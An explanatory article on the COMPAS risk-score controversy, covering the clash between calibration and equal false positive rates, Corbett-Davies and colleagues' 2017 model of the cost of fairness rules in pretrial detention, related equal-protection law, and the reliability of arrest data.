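# Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues on COMPAS and the cost of fairness

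## The COMPAS dispute and the October 2016 Washington Post article

COMPAS is a commercial risk score, from 1 to 10, that courts in the United States use to judge how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again. In May 2016, *Machine Bias*, an article by the news organisation ProPublica, reported that the score was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it (later renamed Equivant), denied this, and both sides drew on the same records. On 17 October 2016, the Washington Post published *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, by Sam Corbett-Davies, Emma Pierson, Avi Feller and Sharad Goel. The article explained that both sides' figures could be correct because each side used its own definition of fairness, and that no score could meet both definitions while black and white defendants had different rearrest rates. *Algorithmic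 decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) then estimated how much fairness rules would reduce public safety. A broader critique of formal fairness definitions followed in 2018, with a rewritten version in 2023.

### The score and ProPublica's finding

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe derives its scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. The questions cover, for example, whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, but not the defendant's race. The company keeps the calculation secret. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Broward County, Florida, uses them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Judges elsewhere have cited them at sentencing,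 although Northpointe co-founder Tim Brennan testified in one appeal that he had not designed the software for that.

ProPublica obtained the Broward scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to court records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Arrest is a proxy for crime, which nobody observes directly. By this measure, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. These shares are called the groups' base rates.

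The reporters counted a medium or high score (5 or more, "flagged" below) as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). These percentages are false positive rates, the share of people who do not reoffend who are labelled high risk. The opposite error was more common among white reoffenders, 48% of whom had a low score, compared with 28% of black reoffenders.

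Some objections to ProPublica's analysis matter less than they first appear to. In a September 2016 rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. When they flagged only the high scores, the false positive rates were 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Both rates are lower than ProPublica's, but the ratio between them is larger. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in applying the two-year cut-off had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the base rates quoted in 2016 are probably too high. The error had little effect on the false positive rates.

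### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe objected to ProPublica's choice of statistic. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* says that ProPublica relied on measures that took no account of the different base rates, and that the score is equally accurate for black and white defendants. The company prefers to compare what percentage of the people COMPAS flagged in each group went on to reoffend. In ProPublica's own tables, the figure is 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

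The two comparisons divide the same counts by different totals. COMPAS flagged 805 black defendants who did not reoffend. They make up 45% of all black defendants who did not reoffend and 37% of all black defendants it flagged. For white defendants, the count is 349 and the shares are 23% and 41%. So a flag was wrong slightly more often for white defendants, but black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend. The denominators are easy to confuse. In its July 2016 answer to Northpointe, ProPublica itself mistakenly described the 45% as a share of "higher risk" black defendants rather than of black defendants who did not reoffend.

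Flores and his co-authors defended the score on the related ground that it was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. They fitted regression models to data on 5,278 black and white defendants from ProPublica's files and found that, once a model included the COMPAS score, adding race did not significantly improve its predictions. ProPublica did not dispute that the score was about equally predictive for both races, but answered that this was the court's perspective. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a score can be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

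### The October 2016 article

Corbett-Davies and colleagues entered the dispute by reanalyzing data on about 5,000 Broward County defendants. They first gave evidence that the scores predict reoffending. Of the defendants with the highest score, 81% reoffended, compared with 22% of those with the lowest. Black and white defendants with the same score also reoffended at nearly the same rate. Among those who scored seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants reoffended.

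Then came the figures behind ProPublica's complaint. The base rate in this sample was 52% for black defendants and 39% for white. COMPAS rated 58% of black defendants medium or high risk and 33% of white defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, the corresponding shares were 42% and 22%. (These differ a little from ProPublica's 45% and 23% because the sample leaves out people whose scores ProPublica could not match to a criminal charge.)

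According to the article, the last pair of numbers follows from the others. In an invented example, a score is applied to two groups of 900 people each. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, as do 30% of the people it does not flag.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 300 |
| Flagged, reoffend (60%) | 360 | 180 |
| Flagged, do not reoffend | 240 | 120 |
| Not flagged, reoffend (30%) | 90 | 180 |
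| Not flagged, do not reoffend | 210 | 420 |
| Base rate | 450/900 = 50% | 360/900 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 240/450 = 53% | 120/540 = 22% |

The reoffense rate among flagged people is the same in both groups, and so is the rate among unflagged people. Yet people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The reverse is true of reoffenders who are missed, who make up 90 of 450 reoffenders (20%) in group A and 180 of 360 (50%) in group B, much as in ProPublica's tables.

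The general rule takes two lines of algebra. Write *p* for a group's base rate, *h* for the reoffending rate among the flagged and *l* for the rate among everyone else. The base rate is an average of *h* and *l*, weighted by how many people fall on each side, so the share flagged has to be

*f* = (*p* − *l*) / (*h* − *l*).

The false positive rate is then the flagged people who do not reoffend, divided by all who do not:

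*f* × (1 − *h*) / (1 − *p*).

If *h* and *l* are the same in both groups, only *p* is left to vary. A higher base rate increases *f* in the numerator and reduces 1 − *p* in the denominator, and both changes raise the false positive rate. Brookings' *Are criminal risk assessment scores racist?* gives the same explanation in words, but overstates the result by concluding that a group with more reoffending will always have the higher false positive rate. This holds when *h* and *l* match across groups, but a court willing to set different cut-offs by race could prevent it.

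In the real data *h* and *l* match only approximately. In the counts that Flores and colleagues published, 65% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, as did 35% and 29% of the unflagged. This does not contradict calibration. As Chouldechova (2017) points out in the longer version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a calibrated score can still give unequal rates above a cut-off, because one group's scores may be higher within that range. The base rates, not these differences, produce the gap that ProPublica found. If one gives both groups the pooled rates from the same counts (63% and 32%) and keeps the actual base rates, the formula yields false positive rates of about 50% for black defendants and 14% for white defendants, a wider gap than the mismatched rates in the real data produce.

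### What the article concluded

The four researchers showed that the two definitions of fairness conflict, and they mostly sided with Northpointe's. They thought equal treatment required calibration, so a score of seven should mean the same chance of rearrest for a black defendant as for a white one. The practical case for this is fairly strong. If a seven meant a 50% chance of rearrest for one race and 65% for the other, a judge who knew this would have a reason to read the score differently depending on the defendant's race.

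However, they wrote that the COMPAS score "may still be biased" and gave two reasons why outsiders could not tell: Northpointe would not disclose its formula, and a calibrated score can still hide discrimination. Arrests may also misstate who commits crimes, for instance where police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily. The arithmetic above cannot settle either point because it takes the recorded outcomes as given.

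In the article, Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues argued that officials should look for other policies because false positives fall more heavily on black defendants. They suggested that jurisdictions consider ending money bail, the cash that a defendant must put up to stay out of jail before trial. Their 2017 paper adds the option of community supervision instead of jail for risky defendants. The idea is to leave the score unchanged and reduce the harm to each person wrongly flagged. The call for other policies seems to be the part of the article that ProPublica's readers had most reason to welcome. Even with milder consequences, though, black defendants who would not reoffend would still be wrongly flagged about twice as often as white defendants who would not.

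### The parallel proofs and ProPublica's answer

Other researchers independently reached the same impossibility result that autumn. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, a score calibrated within each group cannot also have average scores that are equal across groups, both for reoffenders and for non-reoffenders. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a formula relating the false positive rate to the base rate, the share of flagged people who reoffend and the share of reoffenders missed, and used it to explain ProPublica's figures.

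ProPublica took these results as vindication. On 30 December 2016 it reported that the bias it had found "arises inevitably from the test's design", and cited the Washington Post article as part of its evidence. It also reported that Chouldechova had reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. Northpointe declined to comment, and Broward County officials said they had changed nothing.

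Nobody in this exchange disputed the mathematics. But "design" is a slightly misleading word for the gap in false positive rates, because the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues covers any way of assigning risk, including a judge's unaided estimate. The gap therefore does not come from a peculiarity of Northpointe's software. ProPublica's point still holds in a different form, because Northpointe did choose to aim for equal predictive accuracy, and a company that picks this goal in a county where rearrest rates differ between groups has also picked unequal false positive rates.

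Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who spoke to ProPublica for the December article, objected that a score with unequal error rates leaves one group "paying the price for the uncertainty" in its predictions, which is a reason to think Northpointe chose wrongly. The worked example supports the factual part of his objection. The score flags 240 people in group A who never reoffend only because it cannot tell them apart from the 360 who do. A perfect score would flag none of the 240, and the gap in error rates between the groups would vanish. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue that the decision maker should bear the burden of uncertainty instead. If error rates must be equal, a court with poor predictions for one group has to accept worse decisions overall, but it can recover the loss by gathering more predictive data.

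## The 2017 model: why fairness rules lead to different thresholds by race

Hardt and his co-authors accepted that equal error rates could make a court's decisions worse. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* provides a way to calculate how much worse. The four researchers who wrote the Washington Post article worked on this paper with Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat pretrial detention as an optimisation problem, in which the court tries to prevent violent crime without detaining more people than the benefit justifies, and a fairness rule limits how it may do this. Their main result is that, under three popular fairness rules, the best policy generally sets different risk thresholds for detaining black and white defendants.

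### What the court maximises

A decision rule *d*(*X*) gives the probability that the court detains a defendant with visible attributes *X*, such as age, race and criminal history. The outcome *Y* is 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and 0 otherwise. The court does not know *Y* when it decides, so it can at best know the defendant's risk, *p* = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *X*). The constant *c*, between 0 and 1, is the number of violent crimes one detention must prevent, on average, to be worthwhile. If *c* is 0.25, detaining four people is just worthwhile when it prevents one violent crime.

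The value of a decision rule is then

*u*(*d*, *c*) = E[*Y* *d*(*X*)] − *c* E[*d*(*X*)].

The first term is the number of violent crimes prevented per defendant, and the second is the number of detentions per defendant, converted into the same unit. Among people with the same *X*, the detention probability *d*(*X*) is a fixed number and the average of *Y* is *p*. Averaging within each such set of people first, and then across all of them, gives

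*u*(*d*, *c*) = E[*d*(*X*)(*p* − *c*)].

In this form each defendant contributes separately to the total. With *c* at 0.25, detaining someone with a 40% risk adds 0.15, and detaining someone with a 10% risk subtracts 0.15. The court therefore maximizes the total by applying a single threshold, detaining everyone with *p* above *c* and releasing everyone below it. Race may affect the estimate of *p*, if it helps to predict crime, but it does not affect the threshold.

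Corbett-Davies and colleagues call *u* "immediate utility" because it leaves out a policy's long-term effects. It also treats every detention as equally costly, which is a strong assumption. Huq, a co-author, later proposed judging criminal justice algorithms by their lasting effect on racial stratification (Huq 2019).

### The constraints and the theorem

Write *g*(*X*) for a defendant's race and *ℓ*(*X*) for the factors that policymakers regard as legitimate grounds for detention. The three fairness rules are:

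- Statistical parity: E[*d*(*X*) | *g*(*X*)] = E[*d*(*X*)]. The court detains the same share of each group.
- Conditional statistical parity: E[*d*(*X*) | *ℓ*(*X*), *g*(*X*)] = E[*d*(*X*) | *ℓ*(*X*)]. The court detains the same share of each group among defendants with, for example, the same number of prior convictions.
- Equal false positive rates, which the paper calls predictive equality: E[*d*(*X*) | *Y* = 0, *g*(*X*)] = E[*d*(*X*) | *Y* = 0]. The court detains the same share of each group among defendants who would not commit a violent crime.

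None of these rules is enough to determine a policy. A court that detained 30% of defendants by lottery would satisfy all three, as would a court that released everyone. The authors therefore look for the decision rule with the highest *u* among those that satisfy a given constraint.

Their theorem shows that the best rule under statistical parity detains a defendant when *p* is at least *t*<sub>*g*</sub>, a threshold that depends on the defendant's group. The best rule under equal false positive rates has the same form but different thresholds. Under conditional statistical parity, each combination of group and legitimate factors has its own threshold, so black defendants with no prior convictions may face a different threshold from black defendants with four.

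Statistical parity requires a court to detain the same percentage of each group. If that percentage is 30%, the court prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest 30% of each group. The risk threshold is therefore higher in a group with more high-risk members. To choose the best percentage, the court considers detaining slightly more people. This adds defendants at their group's threshold, in proportion to the size of each group, and stops being worthwhile once their average risk falls to *c*. So at the best percentage, the average of the thresholds, weighted by group size, is *c*. Unless the two thresholds are equal, one is above *c* and the other is below it. For conditional statistical parity, the court does the same among defendants who share the same legitimate factors.

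The argument for equal false positive rates is less obvious, because the constraint applies only to people who would not offend. Suppose that a court detains 100 white defendants with a 10% risk and releases 180 white defendants with a 50% risk. The court then reverses both decisions. Releasing the 100 frees 90 people who would not have offended and allows 10 violent crimes. Detaining the 180 locks up 90 people who would not have offended and prevents 90 violent crimes. The false positive rate for white defendants has not changed, so it still equals the rate for black defendants. The court now prevents 80 more crimes and detains 80 more people. The net gain is 80 × (1 − *c*), which is positive because *c* is less than 1.

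The general proof works the same way. Any rule that is not a threshold rule within each group detains some people while releasing riskier people from the same group. Releasing a low-risk person lowers the false positive rate by more than detaining a high-risk person raises it, so the court can replace a few low-risk detainees with a larger number of high-risk ones and keep the rate the same. Because the rate is unchanged, all of the extra detainees are people who would have committed a violent crime. Some threshold rule therefore does better than any given rule of another kind. The result also holds if the false positive rates only need to be approximately equal. Hardt and colleagues had already proposed separate thresholds for each group to equalise error rates, but had not proved that this was the best way to do it.

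The theorem assumes that risk is spread continuously from 0 to 1, with no block of defendants at the same value. Otherwise a threshold might not produce exactly the rate the constraint requires. COMPAS doesn't meet this assumption because it has only ten scores, so a court using it might have to choose at random among defendants with the same score. This limitation seems minor, since a very small amount of smoothing would remove the ties.

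Under the theorem, the thresholds could still coincide if the two groups' risk distributions happened to line up, which the authors think unlikely in practice. Equal base rates would not guarantee equal thresholds, because two groups with the same average risk can still need different thresholds if one has more members at the high end. The impossibility result of Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, applies only when base rates differ.

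### What different thresholds cost

Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a court that detains black defendants at a risk of 0.2 or more and white defendants at 0.1 or more. This court releases a black defendant with a risk of 0.19 and detains a white defendant with a risk of 0.11. If it made the opposite choice, it would still detain one person, but the expected number of violent crimes would fall from 0.19 to 0.11. The different thresholds add 0.08 expected violent crimes for each such pair, or 8 for every 100 pairs.

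The comparison does not require knowing *c*. The authors prove that each value of *c* corresponds to exactly one overall detention rate, so a court that maximises *u* detains the same people as a court that prevents as much crime as possible with a fixed number of jail places. This strengthens their case, because a reader who disputes the value of *c* still has to accept the 0.08.

The same example shows why someone might accept the loss in public safety. Of 100 white defendants with a risk of 0.11, 89 would not commit a violent crime if released, compared with 81 of 100 black defendants with a risk of 0.19. The single threshold therefore detains fewer people needlessly, but in these pairs all of them are black. The objective *u* includes the total but not how the burden is divided between groups. The 0.08 difference also depends on accurate risk estimates. If the black defendant's true risk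 were 0.11 and biased arrest data had raised the estimate to 0.19, the swap would not reduce expected violent crime.

### The equal-protection argument

Corbett-Davies and colleagues add a legal consideration in favour of the single threshold, without claiming that public safety settles the matter. Under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, US courts apply strict scrutiny when the government classifies people by race, which means the government must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. With thresholds of 0.2 for black defendants and 0.1 for white defendants, a black defendant with a risk of 0.15 is released and a white defendant with the same risk is detained. Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that such a policy would probably trigger strict scrutiny. A single threshold doesn't classify defendants by race. It leads to unequal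 detention rates, but the Supreme Court has held since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that unequal effects alone do not violate the clause.

The argument against different thresholds is strong, but its implications for the risk estimates themselves are less clear. The best estimate of *p* uses everything that helps to predict crime, which may include race. The paper gives the example of housing stability, which might predict reoffending less well for minorities than for white defendants. A model that included race could account for this difference. According to the paper, developers usually avoid the legal trouble of using race by dropping factors like housing stability altogether, but discarding information can itself produce discriminatory scores.

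Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks the law gives developers more freedom than this. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she agrees that different thresholds would trigger strict scrutiny and probably fail it. But she argues that an algorithm may use race to decide which other traits to count, so that housing stability would affect the prediction for white defendants but not for black defendants. She relies on two practices that courts allowed without strict scrutiny. In *Morales v. Daley* (2000), a federal district court upheld the census's questions about race. In *Brown v. City of Oneonta* (2000), an appeals court allowed police to search for black men after a victim had described her attacker as black. Hellman concludes from these cases that a racial classification is suspect only if it both directly affects people and relies on a generalisation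 about a racial group. In her view, a model that uses race to weigh housing stability does neither.

The second principle fits better than the first. In Hellman's two-track model, two defendants with identical records but different races could receive different scores, and one could go to jail as a result. That effect is hard to call remote, and filling in a census form has no such effect. Hellman warns that the Supreme Court has not ruled on either practice, and claims only that the question is open. Even if she is right, her argument does little to support the fairness rules, because her proposal improves the estimate of *p* but keeps the same threshold for everyone.

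Other legal scholars were also divided. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warned that courts would probably treat race-aware fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action", and that the case law on university admissions bars formal numerical weights for race whatever their purpose. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, responded to this line of argument by saying that the first question is whether a given use of race is discrimination at all, because strict scrutiny applies only if it is.

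### The law since 2023

Recent rulings have made the argument against different thresholds much stronger. In 2017, a race-conscious policy could still survive strict scrutiny. *Fisher v. University of Texas at Austin* (2016), which Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite, had upheld one in university admissions. *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) then ended such admissions policies. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down a congressional map that the state had drawn to include a second majority-black district. The majority said the Court's precedents had recognised only two interests compelling enough to justify racial discrimination by government: preventing serious dangers in prisons, such as race riots, and remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. The ruling added a third, compliance with the Voting Rights Act, which it read narrowly.

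Equalising false positive rates does not fit any of these interests, though the remedial interest comes closest. A county might be able to document that its own police had unlawfully over-arrested black residents, and argue that it needed different thresholds to correct the damage. But the Supreme Court requires strong evidence that the remedy is necessary, and does not accept the effects of general societal discrimination as a reason.

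*Callais* also weakens Hellman's position without refuting it. The majority described "allowing race to play any part in government decisionmaking" as a departure from the normal constitutional rule, which leaves little room for two-track models. But the case concerned a map drawn with a racial goal, and did not address risk prediction or police descriptions of suspects.

In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) think the danger now extends to developers who never give their model a defendant's race. They point to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), where the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion exam because too few minority firefighters passed. By the same reasoning, an employer that retrained a model to narrow a racial gap might be discriminating. Hellman reads *Ricci* more narrowly, as a case about identifiable people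 who had already studied for the exam. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that this reading is possible and believe the Constitution should not forbid efforts to reduce racial inequality, but they are predicting where the present Court is heading.

The federal government has reduced the legal risk of using a single threshold. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability, which can make an institution answerable for unequal effects without proof of intent, wherever they could. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rule for recipients of federal money. Private plaintiffs had been unable to sue under that rule since 2001, so a county that takes federal funds and uses a single threshold now has less reason to fear a federal challenge over the resulting disparities. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued two opinions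 opposing disparate-impact liability in employment and lending, though such opinions do not bind the courts.

### Reducing harm under a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest three ways a court could keep one threshold for everyone and still reduce the harm to people who would not offend. It could collect more data, raise the threshold or replace jail with community supervision.

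Better data is the most attractive option within the model, because it moves estimates of *p* closer to 0 or 1, which reduces both kinds of error. Hellman also favours greater accuracy and expects it to narrow the gap between groups. Raising the threshold reduces the number of people wrongly detained in every group, but it allows more crime and may not reduce the relative disparity. That disparity grew when Flores and colleagues flagged only high COMPAS scores.

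Supervision works differently because it lowers *c*. The best threshold therefore falls, and the court should supervise some people whom it would not have jailed. The number of false positives would rise, and many of the additional people affected could be black, but each mistake would do much less damage. Hellman also supports this approach and sees the obstacles as practical and political. Supervision prevents less crime than jail if some people offend while supervised, so a court would need to know how well supervision works before setting the new threshold.

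## The Broward County estimates and what they depend on

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's Broward County records to estimate how much the three fairness rules would reduce public safety. They compared policies that each detain 30% of defendants, and found that the fairness rules led to 4% to 9% more violent crime by released defendants than a single threshold did. The estimates use arrests in place of crimes, come from a fairly small sample and treat every detention as equally burdensome. Critics have questioned all of these choices, and researchers working in other settings have found much smaller trade-offs.

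### Design and results

The sample consists of black and white defendants who received a COMPAS score within 30 days of an arrest for something other than an ordinary traffic offence. The researchers kept the 3,377 people who either were arrested for a violent crime within two years of the score or spent at least two years outside jail or prison without such an arrest. They used an arrest for a violent crime within two years as a proxy for *Y* = 1, a violent crime that detention would have prevented.

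COMPAS scores were not ideal as estimates of risk, because they take only ten values and Northpointe did not fit them to Broward County. The researchers therefore trained their own model, a logistic regression that used every recorded trait except race. They judged it by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On defendants outside the training data, the new model's AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS. Adding race did not improve the new model.

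For each fairness rule, the researchers looked for thresholds that would prevent as much violent crime as possible while satisfying the rule and detaining 30% of defendants. They chose 30% because COMPAS rated that share of defendants medium or high risk. For conditional statistical parity, the only factor they treated as legitimate was the number of prior convictions, grouped as 0, 1–2, 3–4 and 5 or more. They split the data at random 100 times, each time training the model and setting the thresholds on 70% of the defendants and measuring the results on the other 30%. The table gives the averages.

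| Fairness rule | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

A "low-risk" detainee is one whom the single threshold would have released. Out of 1,000 defendants, the court detains 300, and under statistical parity 51 of them (17%) are low risk. Because the number of detentions is fixed, 51 riskier defendants are released in their place. The 9% is a relative increase in violent crime among released defendants. The paper gives no absolute numbers, but in a hypothetical case where 70 of the 700 released defendants would commit a violent crime under the single threshold, about 76 would do so under statistical parity.

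The paper also gives no confidence intervals for these estimates. In the whole sample, 17% of detainees is about 170 people, so the 9% estimate comes from comparing roughly 170 defendants with 170 others. The differences between the three rows could be partly due to chance. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that individual models trained on common fairness datasets had "radically different group-specific error rates". When it combined many models, the gap in false positive rates on the COMPAS data was only 1.8% to 3%. Averaging over 100 splits makes the 2017 estimates somewhat less sensitive to this instability, but does not show how far a court's single model might differ from the average.

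The single threshold detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who would not commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues attribute these gaps to different risk distributions: more black defendants have high estimated risks, partly because more of them have prior arrests. To detain 30% of each group instead, the court would have to release a quarter of its black detainees and detain two-thirds more white defendants. The paper describes the trade-off as potentially large, but a reader could reasonably think a 7% increase in violent crime is small enough to accept in order to close an 18-point gap in false positive rates.

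### Whether arrests measure violent crime

Like the Washington Post article, the 2017 paper acknowledges that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods may distort arrest records. Researchers use the term "label bias" for this kind of error in the recorded outcome.

Label bias could make the fairness rules appear to reduce public safety more than they do. Suppose that police arrest 60% of the black defendants who commit a violent crime and 40% of the white defendants who do. A black defendant with a 30% chance of committing a violent crime then has an 18% chance of being arrested for one, and an equally dangerous white defendant has a 12% chance. To apply the same threshold for the risk of crime to everyone, a court would need a higher threshold for the risk of arrest for black defendants. The fairness rules also raise the threshold for black defendants relative to white defendants, so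 part of the estimated 4% to 9% increase in violent crime would not be real. If police instead solved a smaller share of the violent crimes that black defendants commit, the estimates would be too low.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues answer that biased policing distorts the record of serious crimes less than that of minor ones. They cite Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), who note that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences is in line with victims' reports and with what people say about their own offending. (Lowenkamp also co-wrote the rejoinder to ProPublica.)

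Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute this in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. Some of their clearest evidence is that black people account for 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. Those figures do not count directly against the 2017 estimates, which use only violent arrests as the outcome. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite broader evidence from a meta-analysis by Kochel, Wilson and Mastrofski (2011), which found that police were consistently more likely to arrest black suspects than white ones.

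Their evidence on violent crime itself is weaker. They cite research that found no support for higher violent offending among black people after controlling for factors such as socioeconomic conditions and neighbourhood crime rates. But these controls remove differences that matter for prediction, because a court predicting risk needs to know how often defendants offend, whatever the reason. They also argue that black people's share of violent arrests is larger than their share of convictions, which would suggest that police arrest them on weaker evidence. However, they compare FBI arrest figures for 2015 with state court convictions for 2006.

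The evidence seems good enough to prefer arrests for violent crime to all arrests as a measure of offending, but not to treat them as unbiased. Goel has since been more cautious. In a 2024 paper with Michael Zanger-Tishler and Julian Nyarko, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote, he wrote that it is difficult and perhaps impossible to estimate the risk of true offending directly. The three also point out that giving a model more information can make its estimates of that risk worse. For example, a defendant's neighbourhood may help to predict arrest only because police patrol it heavily, and a model that uses it would then predict arrests better but crime worse.

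Sandra Mayson, a law professor, goes further in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2018). She argues that if officials cannot measure a risk without racial distortion, that risk cannot justify state coercion at all. Where they can measure it reliably, she wants them to respond with support rather than restraint whenever possible. On her view, a court that distrusts its arrest data has no good basis for detaining anyone on predicted risk, whether it uses one threshold or two.

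### Problems in the COMPAS data

The 2017 sample probably contains the error that *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found. ProPublica could not follow people scored after 1 April 2014 for a full two years, but kept those who were arrested again and dropped the rest. This left 998 extra reoffenders in its general file, and its file on violent reoffending has the same flaw. The 2017 paper's sampling rule also keeps people who either completed the two years or reoffended sooner, and the paper gives no cut-off date.

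The error inflates the rate of violent arrests, so it would exaggerate any absolute number of crimes calculated from the sample. It probably affects the table less, because the table gives relative increases. If the extra reoffenders resemble the others, they raise the number of crimes under the single threshold and the number that a fairness rule adds by about the same proportion. They do look similar in the general file, where 62% of the extra reoffenders had medium or high COMPAS scores, compared with 63% of the rest. The false positive rates of 32% and 14% should also change little, since they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

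The sampling rule has another problem that a cut-off date would not fix. Someone who spent much of the two years in jail or prison is in the sample only if police arrested them for a violent crime. The data therefore leave out many of the people judges considered most dangerous and locked up, except those who reoffended. Two years is also a long time to use as a substitute for the period before trial. If a case ends after six months, pretrial detention could not have prevented a crime in the second year.

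In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues found many possible errors in pretrial datasets of this kind, besides the biased outcome. Officials may record a defendant's race by observation instead of asking, and racial categories are unstable. Records of past arrests and convictions can also carry racial bias. *It's COMPASlicated* concludes that such datasets offer limited support for claims about real-world outcomes. Other researchers have taken this warning seriously. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) kept its COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with earlier work, and the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that an algorithm's true accuracy and fairness may differ significantly from what biased data show.

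The warning about criminal records applies especially to conditional statistical parity. Violent crime rises least under this rule, by an estimated 4%, because the rule allows detention rates to differ between people with different numbers of prior convictions. If biased policing produced some of those convictions, part of that bias counts as a legitimate reason for detention under the rule.

Prior convictions are also an input to the risk model. If a conviction record meant something different for black and white defendants, adding race to the model should have improved its predictions, but the researchers found that it did not improve the AUC. This is reassuring only about predictions of arrest. If the same policing inflated both black defendants' records and their later arrests, the records would still predict the arrests, and the test would not detect either error.

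### The cost of a detention

The model gives every detention the same cost, *c*, and treats all violent crimes as equally harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say they could relax both assumptions without much change to their formal results, but that individual costs are hard to estimate. In their example, detaining a defendant who is the sole caretaker of her children arguably does more harm than detaining one without children. They would allow judges some discretion in such cases, provided it does not introduce new bias.

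Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that immediate utility may be a poor measure of long-term effects. They note that favouring minority loan applicants, for example, might eventually lead to a more productive distribution of wealth.

Huq, one of the co-authors, later made these effects central to his analysis. In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), he argues that the leading fairness metrics from computer science are not sufficient, and that a criminal justice algorithm should be judged by the net burden it places on a racial minority. That burden extends well beyond the people a court detains. Huq cites estimates that roughly one in three black men will be incarcerated during their lifetime, and emphasises the harm to children separated from their parents.

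These wider harms could change the result of the 2017 model without changing its mathematics. Suppose they make the cost of a detention 0.25 for black defendants and 0.20 for white defendants. The court then maximises utility by using those values as its thresholds, even without a fairness rule, and requiring a single threshold would reduce utility.

Huq's proposal does not justify the fairness rules, however. His article has a section headed "The Irrelevance of False Positive Rates", and the thresholds that minimise the net burden would not necessarily equalise any particular rate. A net measure would also have to include the victims of additional violent crime, some of whom would belong to the same minority. A court that openly weighed harms differently by race would face the same constitutional objection as one that used different thresholds by race for any other reason.

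### Other measurements of the trade-off

One early result seems to contradict the 2017 estimates by suggesting that fairness need not reduce accuracy. ProPublica reported that when Chouldechova equalised the error rates of the COMPAS scores, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants and stayed at 59% for white defendants.

But these percentages appear to be the share of flagged people who reoffended, since the starting figures match that share in ProPublica's original tables. Overall accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally, was 64% and 67%. A higher cut-off for black defendants makes a flag more reliable, because the people still flagged are riskier on average, but it also misses more reoffenders. Both effects can be roughly estimated from ProPublica's counts. If the false positive rate for black defendants fell to the white rate of 23%, COMPAS would wrongly flag about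 420 of them instead of 805. If 69% of flags were then correct, it would correctly flag about 940 reoffenders instead of 1,369. Overall accuracy would hardly change, because about 380 fewer false alarms would nearly offset the 430 or so additional missed reoffenders.

Under the 2017 paper's method, those two errors would not cancel out. The method holds the number of detentions fixed and counts violent crime, whereas Chouldechova's change flags about 800 fewer people. To keep the total the same, a court would have to detain about 800 others, and the cost of fairness depends on how much less dangerous they are than the people it released.

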